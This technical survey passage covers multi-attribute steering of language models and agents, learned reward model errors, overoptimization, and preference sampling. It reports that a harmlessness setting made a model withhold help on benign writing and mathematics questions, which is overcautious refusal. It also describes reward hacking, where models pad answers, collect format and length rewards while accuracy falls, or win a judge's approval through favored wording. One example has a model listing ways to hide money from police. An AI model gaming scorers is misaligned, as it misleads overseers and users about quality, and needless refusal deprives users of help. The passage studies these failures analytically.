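Each setting gave the best result on its own test, so the tokens work. But asking for harmlessness instead of helpfulness cut the helpfulness score from 7.11 to 4.09 on ordinary questions about subjects such as writing and mathematics. Answering those questions well rarely requires causing harm, so most of this loss is unlikely to be a real trade-off. The safety examples came from different datasets than the helpfulness and honesty ratings, so the model may have seen high harmlessness mainly on dangerous prompts, where the right response is often to refuse, and learned to associate the token with withholding help.

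Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69 for their model, compared with 6.71 for the best competing method trained on the same data. But no single setting of their model scored above 6.71. The 7.69 average combines three settings by taking the best score in each column, so it applies to a user who always knows which attribute matters for the next question.

Setting more attributes can help. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model answered a question about how to hide money from law enforcement by listing offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness also set to 5, it warned against breaking the law and suggested legal ways to manage wealth. This single example suggests that users should not rely on the model to maintain an attribute they haven't set.

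### Changing some attributes and measuring all of them

Demonstrations of control often report only the attribute that the user changed. In *HelpSteer*, increasing the verbosity score raised average length from 422 to 1,125 characters, and increasing the complexity score raised the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1. The paper gives no figures for how correctness or helpfulness changed at the same time.

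Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts, specifying changes to three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and leaving the fourth alone, then measured all four. In real conversations, users ask for some combinations, such as "more formal and longer", more often than others, so the researchers drew their requests evenly from the possible combinations to give "more formal but shorter" equal weight.

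The measure of side effects is the text's movement off the requested direction divided by its total movement. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model raises both difficulty and length by 0.5. The total movement is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the measure is 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the lowest median of the models tested, at 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested direction as along it. Each request involved three attributes, so the figure also includes changes in the wrong proportions, not only changes to the attribute that should have stayed fixed.

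Larger models were better at making changes of the right size. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects remained high in every family, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Interference also appears in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered sentiment, topic and formality by adjusting internal features associated with each, then used classifiers to measure how much the untargeted attributes changed. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, applying the same adjustment at every step shifted those attributes by up to 57 percentage points.

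Part of the problem is that attributes develop at different times. In MDLM, half of the change in topic features occurs within the first 2 percent of the process, while half of the change in sentiment takes 23 percent. A constant push on one attribute therefore continues after that attribute has settled, while others are still forming. Zhou and colleagues concentrated the push on the steps where the target attribute was developing, which reduced the largest shift to 33 points. This reduction does not seem to have come simply from weaker steering, because when the researchers targeted one attribute at a time in MDLM, both schedules achieved nearly the same average confidence in the target, 89.1 and 89.5 percent.

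A shift of 33 points is still large. Zhou and colleagues note that some interference is unavoidable because attributes such as positive sentiment and formality naturally go together. Part of the shift may also come from the formality classifier, if cheerful wording affects its scores.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader evaluation suite that measures how strongly the text expresses the requested concept, along with unintended changes in fluency, general ability and safety. A developer would also need to test attributes such as length and formality, since a model could stay fluent and capable while writing longer and more formal text than the user wanted.

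### Joint control with ORBIT

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) examined how attributes interact inside a model using activation steering, which changes the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) while it writes. The steering direction for "concise", for example, is the average difference between the model's activations when it is told to be brief and when it is told to be long-winded.

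The simplest way to steer two attributes at once is to add both of their directions to the model's activations. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the directions for concise and expert writing had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly oppose each other. If each direction has length 1, adding both moves the activations by only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each. The directions for casual and empathetic writing had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so adding both moves the activations by 1.46 along each and may overshoot.

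ORBIT instead finds a small subspace that contains all the requested directions. For each token, it checks which attributes the activations oppose and combines the directions of those attributes into a target. It then rotates the part of the activations inside the subspace toward that target, leaving their overall size and the part outside the subspace unchanged.

Ghasemi and colleagues used HelpSteer's attributes to compare ORBIT with two methods that require training. They steered a Llama 3 model toward more helpful, more coherent and less verbose answers on 500 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 4 using HelpSteer's guidelines.

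| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-STEER made answers longer, the opposite of the request. ORBIT was the only method that shortened them without making them less helpful or coherent, but it lowered verbosity by only 0.2 points and left helpfulness essentially unchanged. The test also covered only one combination, and the results omit correctness and complexity, so it doesn't show that a user could set the attributes independently.

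Other results suggest that steering is much easier when the requested changes usually go together. When Ghasemi and colleagues asked the small Llama model for a more casual and less expert tone, casualness rose from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 and expertise fell from 7.3 to 1.4, with some loss of coherence. When they asked for writing both more concise and more expert, expertise, which had little room to rise, went from 7.5 to 7.7, and concision rose only from 5.8 to 6.4 despite having plenty of room.

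Control also weakened as more tones were requested. With one requested tone, ORBIT raised its score by 2.9 points on average in the same model. With two, the tone that improved least gained 0.3 points, and with three it lost 1.0. Some decline is expected, because the lowest of several changes tends to be lower than a single change. The judge may also be unreliable here. The unsteered model averaged 3.8 in the tests of single tones and 5.2 in the tests of three, although each tone appeared equally often in both. This suggests that the judge scores a tone differently when it rates several together, which would be a correlation in the ratings and not in the model.

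### Repairs

Chang and colleagues found that changes to the prompt, such as telling the model not to alter anything else, did little to reduce side effects. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked much better. The models can therefore often produce the requested combination, but they don't do so reliably. However, this method takes up to 128 attempts per request and needs a trustworthy way to score them.

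Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on balanced requests using reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for getting closer to the request and gave more weight to examples from rare parts of the range. The training covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in just one of them. The trained model did about as well as the best of 128 attempts and separated the two attributes better, though side effects remained.

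Reweighting can't supply missing examples. Five levels of helpfulness and five of verbosity make 25 combinations, each of which would make up 4 percent of a balanced dataset. Responses with helpfulness 4 and verbosity 0 make up an estimated 1.6 percent of HelpSteer, so each would need to count 2.5 times. But if a combination has only one or two examples, counting them hundreds of times mostly teaches the model their quirks.

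Developers can also create the missing examples as counterfactual data, which contains versions of the same answer that differ in one attribute, such as the same facts in 100 and in 400 words. In the earlier example, one such pair would rule out the idea that helpfulness determines length. *HelpSteer2* used a related approach, in which SteerLM models generated some of the responses to match randomly chosen scores. That increases variety, but a model that can't separate the attributes will not produce responses that accurately match unusual combinations of scores.

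The pairs must also differ in only one attribute. In ORBIT's data, the instructions for an expert tone ask for advanced terminology and research citations, which add length, while those for a concise tone ask for minimal words. These instructions may cause some of the opposition between the two directions.

Another option is to decorrelate the labels by subtracting the score that helpfulness predicts from each correctness score. In HelpSteer2, a response with helpfulness 4 has a predicted correctness of about 4, so an actual score of 3 would become −1. The new label has a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, less than half a step on the rating scale, and much of that may be disagreement between annotators. This adds no information to the data, and users would have to request "more correct than its helpfulness suggests" instead of a level of correctness.

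Developers can similarly make steering directions orthogonal. Removing the part of the expert direction that opposes concision leaves a direction that, in the linear picture, raises expertise without affecting concision. Scaled to length 1, this direction has 89 percent of the original effect on expertise. ORBIT does not do this; the "orthogonal" in its name refers to the coordinate axes of the shared subspace. A target halfway between the concise and expert directions still has a cosine of only 0.52 with each, compared with 0.71 if they were perpendicular. MAT-STEER encourages orthogonal directions during training, but its results on HelpSteer were the worst in the table, so orthogonality alone is evidently not enough.

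Zhou and colleagues reduce the overlap between attributes by adjusting only the 20 internal features that best distinguish each one, because lower-ranked features increasingly affect correlated attributes as well. The selected sets still share a few features, and even features that are not shared can have overlapping effects on the finished text.

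## Errors in learned reward models and attribute predictors

The Snake agent had accurate, hand-written rewards but still ate fewer corpses as the weight on corpses rose. A language model usually learns its objectives from a scorer, either a reward model or an attribute predictor, which can itself be wrong. The model may then satisfy the preference exactly as the scorer measures it and still miss what the user meant.

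### A helpfulness score that favors length

Suppose a reward model for helpfulness gives each answer its true quality Q plus half its length L, because the people who rated its training data were impressed by long answers. The brevity score is simply −L. A user who enters weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity wants the model to maximize 0.8Q − 0.2L. It actually maximizes

0.8(Q + 0.5L) + 0.2(−L) = 0.8Q + 0.2L.

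Each extra unit of length raises the total by 0.2 even if it adds nothing to quality, so answers get longer even though the user gave brevity some weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.6Q − 0.1L, so each unit of padding lowers it by 0.1. The last column shows the weights that would produce the same goal if the helpfulness score were accurate.

| Weights entered | Intended goal | Actual goal | Equivalent accurate weights |
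|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8Q − 0.2L | 0.8Q + 0.2L | none |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67Q − 0.33L | 0.67Q | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6Q − 0.4L | 0.6Q − 0.1L | (0.86, 0.14) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4Q − 0.6L | 0.4Q − 0.4L | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2Q − 0.8L | 0.2Q − 0.7L | (0.22, 0.78) |

The bias has changed the trade-off that each preference vector represents. A controllability test could easily miss this, because raising the brevity weight still shortens the answers, and the rank correlation between the weight and the brevity of the answers can be perfect.

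A user who knew about the bias could compensate by entering weights of 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.43 for brevity, which gives the goal that 0.8 and 0.2 should have given. This works only because the brevity score measures length, the feature that the helpfulness model wrongly rewards. If the helpfulness model rewarded flattery instead, and no other objective measured flattery, the user could remove the bonus only by giving helpfulness no weight.

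### Copying errors and searching for them

Supervised conditioning, as in SteerLM, reproduces labeling errors but does not optimize for them. If the attribute predictor gives padded answers a high helpfulness score, a model conditioned on high helpfulness learns to pad its answers about as often as the high-scoring answers in its training data are padded, but training does not reward it for padding more than that.

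Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection favor answers whose scores are mistakenly high. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score. Best-of-10 selection returns an answer with the trick about 1 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent. If a tenth of all answers have the top label, a model that imitates top-labeled answers produces the trick 1 percent of the time, however long it trains.

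*HelpSteer2* allows a rough comparison of PPO and SteerLM because it used the same reward model for both. The PPO run maximized 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence. The MT-Bench score, which measures general helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, the paper's outside measure of correctness, fell from 60.3 to 56.3 percent, even though correctness had the largest coefficient. The SteerLM model, trained on the reward model's scores, got 59.2 percent. *HelpSteer2* suggests that PPO's prompts may have included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses, to keep the model from drifting. The two runs also used different prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

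Conditioning can still exploit a scorer's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the danger depends on where those errors lie. A method that can move far from the original model may reach larger errors, but a small change is enough to exploit an error close to ordinary behavior. In a production system he describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by using words the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. Attribute scores are part of the prompt too, so an operator who tries many settings and keeps the one the predictor rates best is also selecting for the predictor's errors.

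### SteerLM 2.0

Since the original SteerLM does not enforce the requested scores, *HelpSteer2* introduces a version that trains the model to match them. Bayes' rule supplies the target:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, a is the list of requested scores and y is an answer. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the answer, and P(a | x, y) is the reward model's probability that the answer deserves the requested scores. The reward model outputs only one number per attribute, so the method uses a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a fixed range, to turn that number into a probability for each possible level.

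Suppose an ordinary model writes a long answer 70 percent of the time and a short one 30 percent of the time. The user asks for low verbosity, and the reward model gives the long answer a 0.1 probability of matching that request and the short one 0.6. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.07 and 0.18, which normalize to a target of 28 percent long and 72 percent short.

To approach this target, the method samples ten answers per prompt from the original SteerLM model. It raises the probability of answers whose share is larger under the target than under the current model, and lowers the probability of the others. If the current model writes the long and short answers equally often, the short answer's share is 22 points below its target and the long answer's is 22 points above.

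Two rounds of this training raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28, while three other tests stayed level or fell slightly. *HelpSteer2* used only one setting, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The results therefore don't show whether the method makes a model follow requests for other settings more closely.

An agent that perfectly matches the requested scores can still miss the user's preference, because the scorer makes errors. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary answers are both very helpful and very short. The scorer correctly accepts 90 percent of them but also wrongly accepts 3 percent of all other answers. Only 23 percent of the answers it accepts then meet the request. If 30 percent of ordinary answers met the request, the figure would be 93 percent. Matching improves on an unconditioned model in both cases, but most of the output for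 the rarer request is still wrong.

As *HelpSteer2* notes, supervised fine-tuning has the same target as SteerLM 2.0 if its training data follow the right distribution. SteerLM 2.0 can therefore correct a model that has learned the labels poorly, but not errors in the labels. The target limits how much SteerLM 2.0 can amplify an error. In the example with the unusual request, the scorer accepts about 4 percent of ordinary answers, so no answer can become more than about 26 times as likely as before. The limit is higher for rarer requests.

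### How overoptimization develops

Reward maximization has no such built-in limit, and it can lead to overoptimization, in which further increases in the learned score lower the true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one, whose score they called the gold score.

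The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

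Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Larger language models did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. The gold score was also a model's output, so these curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. Divergence from human judgment might follow a different pattern.

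*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the information in the preference data limits the true reward that optimization can reach.

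A weighted total of rewards can also mislead when every reward in it is valid. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a total rising while answer accuracy falls, because the model has learned to collect the rewards for format and length. For example, if the weights are 0.4 for correctness and 0.3 each for format and length, a wrong answer in the right format and length scores 0.6, while a correct answer that fails on both scores 0.4. If the user accepts that trade-off, the model is obeying. It has failed only if the user expected correctness to come first, in which case a fixed weighted sum was the wrong way to state the request.

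### How the risk varies with the preference vector

Adding a second reward can make a model exploit the first one less. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained on automatically checkable rewards learned to simplify or omit backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences reduced and delayed this, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) similarly argues that a model has more trouble gaming several attribute scores at once.

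In a preference-conditioned agent, this protection should weaken toward the extremes, where one reward has nearly all the weight. In the length example, the brevity weight stops the padding only when it is at least a third. One extreme may also be riskier than the other. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes that reward models that predict human choices less accurately are easier to exploit. If so, an agent becomes less reliable as the user moves weight toward its least accurate reward model.

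Random errors can produce the opposite pattern. Gao and colleagues show that if a score equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in the score that is real is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

Suppose there are two objectives, and the true values and errors all have variance 1. With all the weight on one objective, half of the gain is real. At equal weights, the real share is (1 + r)/(2 + r), where r is the correlation between the two true values among the candidate answers. This is 60 percent when r = 0.5 but only 33 percent when r = −0.5. When objectives conflict, their true values partly cancel in the total but the errors don't, so noise affects selection more at intermediate weights than at the extremes, and testing only the extremes would miss this.

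### Rewards learned from comparisons

Control agents can also learn their rewards from judgments. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains a single preference-conditioned policy this way, using a method called Pb-MORL. A teacher compares two short segments of behavior under a given preference vector w. A reward model learns a separate reward for each objective, so that the segment with the higher total, weighted by w, is the one the teacher is likely to prefer.

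Mu and colleagues prove that maximizing the learned reward yields the best policy for a given preference w if the reward model agrees perfectly with the teacher about every pair of segments. The proof doesn't establish how much a small disagreement could reduce performance.

Mu and colleagues compared Pb-MORL with the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true rewards. Pb-MORL's teacher was a program that used those rewards to choose between segments. The two methods had about equal expected utility in Deep Sea Treasure and in a task with six nutritional objectives. In a game about gathering gold and gems, Pb-MORL had a lower hypervolume, and Mu and colleagues suspect that the reward model was imprecise in unusual situations.

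Pb-MORL had a higher expected utility than its competitor in simulated energy storage and highway driving. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of preferences, but the teacher's choices contained no information beyond the true rewards, so the advantage must come from easier learning rather than a better statement of the goal. In the highway simulation, the competing agent's performance dropped sharply during training and recovered slowly.

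These tests use the agent's true return at each preference vector w, but they average over all the vectors, so they could miss heavy losses near the extremes.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested more extreme preferences. Its method trains a separate reward model for each of several teachers with different priorities. The paper compared how the learned and true rewards ranked single moments of behavior and how they ranked whole policies. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

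| Task | Moments (Spearman's ρ) | Policies (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.710 | 0.939 |
| Closing a drawer | 0.520 | 0.359 |

The HalfCheetah reward model is much less accurate than the Hopper model on individual steps, but it ranks policies about as well. These errors may cancel out over an episode, so developers should also check reward models on whole episodes.

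In experiments by Adikari and colleagues, learned rewards did not become less reliable as the teachers' preferences grew more extreme. On HalfCheetah, they moved two teachers' weights on speed and effort from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Agents trained on the learned rewards still earned at least about 90 percent of the true return of agents trained on the true rewards. On Hopper, they earned 81 to 87 percent with the original teachers and 86 to 97 percent with teachers who disagreed more.

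LEMUR trains six separate policies, collects new comparisons for each teacher's preference, and credits each teacher with the best return from any of the policies. A preference-conditioned agent, by contrast, has to use its reward model at preferences that may differ from those behind the comparisons, where the model's scores can be badly wrong. Suppose one reward model scores a behavior (10, 0) on two objectives and another scores it (0, 15). For a teacher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both totals are 6, so this teacher's choices cannot distinguish the models. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are 9 and 1.5.

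LEMUR varies the weights slightly from question to question, typically by about 0.09 for a weight of 0.6. Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that this identifies the separate rewards only near the teacher's own preference. Pb-MORL draws its weights from the whole range, which suits a conditioned agent better but is hard for human teachers, who would have to judge behavior as if speed had a weight of, say, exactly 0.37. In LEMUR's only test with people, the researchers themselves acted as teachers and made 200 comparisons each.

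### Repairs

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained for the same objective. If their errors are independent, averaging four models cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the real share of a gain from 50 to 80 percent in the single-objective case above. More cautious methods use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), Coste and colleagues practically eliminated overoptimization with these methods. But *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

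Shared errors are a likely reason for the difference. If every model learned from raters who favored length, each one scores Q + 0.5L, and so do their average and their minimum. The models also have to score the same objective, because taking the lowest score across different objectives brings the goal close to Chebyshev scalarization, which changes what w means. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, but this can't remove a bias they all share either.

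Constraints limit how far the agent can pursue a faulty score. The most common constraint is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) argues that such constraints often leave some of the model's potential unused. Constraints also give little protection against scoring errors close to ordinary behavior, and the same penalty may be too weak for some preference vectors and too strong for others.

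*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead combines preference weights on some objectives with minimum levels on others. This helps if the system can measure the constrained quantity accurately. In the length example, capping length at 10 units limits the false bonus to 5 points. Requiring a biased helpfulness score of at least 8 is much less useful, because an answer with quality 3 and length 10 meets that minimum.

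Length correction subtracts the estimated effect of length from the score. Subtracting exactly 0.5L would fully correct the score in the example, but the right amount is hard to know because extra detail is sometimes useful. If the developer subtracts 0.8L, the helpfulness score becomes Q − 0.3L, and a request for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has the effect of 0.65 and 0.35. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that length correction did not reduce overoptimization and might even have made it worse. *HelpSteer2* instead trains its reward model to predict verbosity as a separate score, which should help the model distinguish length from quality.

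Developers can also retrain the reward model on the agent's new behavior. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds narrowed the gap between learned and gold scores, at a rate that depended on how the researchers combined old and new comparisons. Adikari and colleagues argue that a fixed reward model explains why a competing method's returns on Hopper peaked and then declined. LEMUR retrains its reward models throughout, but all its comparisons show behavior from an exploration phase before the main training, so the teachers never judge tricks that the policies learn later.

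A final option is to leave the scorers unchanged and adjust their weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the mixture of several models on a small number of answers with trusted scores. In the length example, a similar procedure could correct requested weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.57 and 0.43. For a preference-conditioned agent, the developer would need separate trusted scores for each objective, because tuning on a single overall score would fit the agent to one user's trade-off.

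## Preferences absent from training

Accurate scores do not help an agent with a request that its training never covered. Papers often report that an agent handles unseen preferences, but this can mean four things, which differ greatly in difficulty:

- A preference vector w between trained ones. A robot trained at speed weights of 0.4 and 0.5 receives 0.45.
- A preference vector outside the trained region. A robot trained at speed weights up to 0.6 receives 0.9.
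- A target that no policy can reach. A user asks for the sprint's speed of 10 together with the stroll's energy saving of 9.
- A new objective. A user wants the robot to be quiet, but its training had no reward for quietness.

Success on preferences between the trained vectors is little evidence of success on other untrained preferences. Suppose a developer trains the walking robot only at speed weights from 0 to 0.6. The stroll is the best gait at all of them, so a robot that ignores its input and always strolls passes every test in that range. At 0.9 it still strolls and earns a weighted return of 6.3, although the sprint would earn 9.2. If the preference is an unreachable target, the agent has no correct response to learn, so its behavior depends on incidental details of training. Most networks have no input for a new objective such as noise, and rewards for speed and energy don't measure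 it.

### How sampling decides what an agent practices

Most training methods draw w at random, so the sampling distribution determines which preferences the agent trains on. Uniform sampling rarely puts nearly all the weight on one objective when there are many. With K objectives, the vectors in which a given weight exceeds 0.9 form a copy of the whole set, scaled to a tenth of its length in every dimension. The set has K − 1 dimensions because the weights sum to 1, so the copy fills 0.1^(K−1) of it. That is 10 percent for two objectives and 0.01 percent for five. In 100,000 episodes with five objectives, a robot would get about ten with a weight above 0.9 on saving energy.

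Expected utility can hide the resulting weakness because it usually averages over the same distribution. With five objectives, only 0.05 percent of vectors have a weight above 0.9, so an agent could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its score. Sampling weights by drawing five random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their total makes extremes even rarer, reducing the chance that a given weight exceeds 0.9 from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 790,000.

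In its simplest form, the Dirichlet distribution has one setting, α, which a developer can use to adjust the spread. At α = 1 the distribution is uniform. Higher values concentrate w near equal weights, and lower values push it toward the corners, where one objective has all the weight. The table gives the chance that a given weight exceeds 0.9.

| Objectives | α = 5 | α = 1 (uniform) | α = 0.5 |
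|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Cone sampling draws only weight vectors within a fixed angle of a chosen direction. Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL in a cone of 22.5 degrees around equal weights, where no weight can exceed 0.71 with two objectives or 0.37 with five. If an agent has trained only in that cone, a request for speed alone is far from any preference it was trained on.

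A fixed grid of preference vectors always includes the corners. With steps of 0.1 and five objectives, the grid has 1,001 vectors, and 25 of them (2.5 percent) give one objective a weight of at least 0.9. That is 50 times the share under uniform sampling, but more training at the corners leaves less for the middle.

### Rewards-in-Context and its target scores

A method can also turn an ordinary preference vector into an unreachable target. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores every response in a dataset with several reward models, writes the scores into the prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tunes a language model to reproduce the response. This resembles SteerLM, except that the user enters a preference vector, which the method has to translate into target scores.

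Most responses in the dataset have middling scores on both rewards, and few lie near the Pareto front. The method therefore adds a second stage, which prompts the fine-tuned model for the highest score on every reward except one and a random target score on that one. It then scores the new responses, discards those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and fine-tunes on the rest together with filtered original data. Two rounds of this stage improved the front. The whole procedure took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 1,477 for training five separate models by reinforcement learning.

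The simplest translation makes each target proportional to its preference weight. This asks for mediocre answers at equal weights, and it produced worse fronts than two alternatives. One divides w by its length before scaling, so that balanced requests get higher targets. The other, the default, gives every objective with a weight of at least 1/N the maximum target, where N is the number of objectives, and lowers the target in proportion for smaller weights. Suppose two rewards both range from −2 to 2 in the data:

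| Requested w | Proportional targets | Targets from scaled w | Default targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, −0.8) | (1.7, −0.4) | (2, 0.4) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8) | (2, 2) |

At equal weights, the default target is the best score on both rewards. If the rewards conflict, no response has these scores, so the model has to extrapolate from responses that fall short in various ways. The good fronts suggest that it often extrapolates usefully. But training does not specify which reward to sacrifice, so the balance the user gets is partly due to chance.

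With three objectives, the default translation also discards information. Requests for (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both become the maximum on the first two rewards and the minimum on the third, so the model receives identical prompts. Whenever two weights are at least 1/3, which is true of a third of all preference vectors, the targets depend only on the smallest weight. Further training cannot undo this preference collapse because it happens before the model receives the prompt.

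### MOC and its held-out preference vectors

*One Model for All* introduces MOC, a method that puts the preference vector in the prompt and trains the model by reinforcement learning. The model was trained on 11 vectors for each pair of rewards, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and then tested on four groups of other vectors. The first weight in each test vector was a whole number drawn from 1 to 100 and divided by 100.

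They measure control with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They rank the model's outputs by the balance between the two average rewards, so τ measures whether the balance shifted in the requested direction, but not whether the rewards were high. Each cell below lists the results for the four groups.

| Rewards | Method | Hypervolume | Kendall's τ |
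|---|---|---|---|
| Humor, helpfulness | MOC | 17.0, 19.7, 17.4, 19.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 16.7, 16.3, 16.3, 16.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | MOC | 15.0, 14.1, 13.3, 15.6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 9.5, 10.4, 9.3, 9.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 |

MOC ordered every group correctly and had the higher hypervolume each time. The groups seem small, though. Every τ is a multiple of 0.2, which fits five vectors per group, so a τ of 0.8 would mean one wrong pair out of ten. Holding out vectors also matters less for Rewards-in-Context, which is never trained on preference vectors and has to translate all of them.

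This test covers only interpolation, as He and colleagues state, because the training set contains the corners and every valid vector lies between trained ones. Training on the two corners alone would also meet that condition, but the actual test is far easier because the trained weights are multiples of 0.1, so no held-out speed or humor weight is more than 0.05 from a trained one. Unless the researchers removed multiples of 0.1 from their draws, about a tenth of the held-out vectors were training vectors. The test still has some value, because the model reads the weights as text and has to treat 0.37 as a number close to 0.4.

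He et al. also report no significant drop in hypervolume on the held-out vectors, but they caution against comparing these figures with those for the trained vectors, which cover more of the front. That leaves no baseline for measuring a drop. A harder test would leave the corners and their neighbors out of training, for example by using only weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and then evaluate the agent at 0 and 1.

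Control was weaker with three objectives. On 11 vectors that included the corners, the average τ between each weight and its reward was 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Even a perfect agent can score below 1 on a set like this, because the other weights change too. If He and colleagues used the default translation for Rewards-in-Context, part of its low score comes from that translation giving weights of 1/3 and 1 the same target.

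He and colleagues also tested which part of MOC's training objective provides the control, using a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

The penalty for straying from w clearly helps, but it fails when used alone. The scale of the rewards may explain why. MOC normalizes each reward so that the running average counts as 1 and a score two standard deviations lower counts as 0. The penalty's target is therefore an average score on an objective with all the weight and a poor score on one with none. The target is never above average, so only the weighted sum pushes the rewards up.

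### Asking for a return directly

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) use imitation to train control agents that take a desired return as input instead of a preference vector. After each episode, the method labels every step with the return the agent earned from that step to the end and the number of steps remaining. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and these labels. At run time, the user picks a return, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward it just received from the return it still has to earn.

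The network can be expected to reproduce returns like those in its data, and Reymond and colleagues consider it reliable beyond them only for marginally higher returns. To explore, their method therefore picks a non-dominated return from the data, raises the target for one objective slightly, and attempts the new target. The size of the increase is random, up to the standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns. The agent thus reaches higher returns in small steps, and each success becomes training data for the next attempt.

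This method found all ten trade-offs in Deep Sea Treasure, including those that are not optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives. It also worked in artificial grid worlds with up to nine objectives. A user who chooses from the list of achieved returns never makes an impossible request, at least when actions have predictable results.

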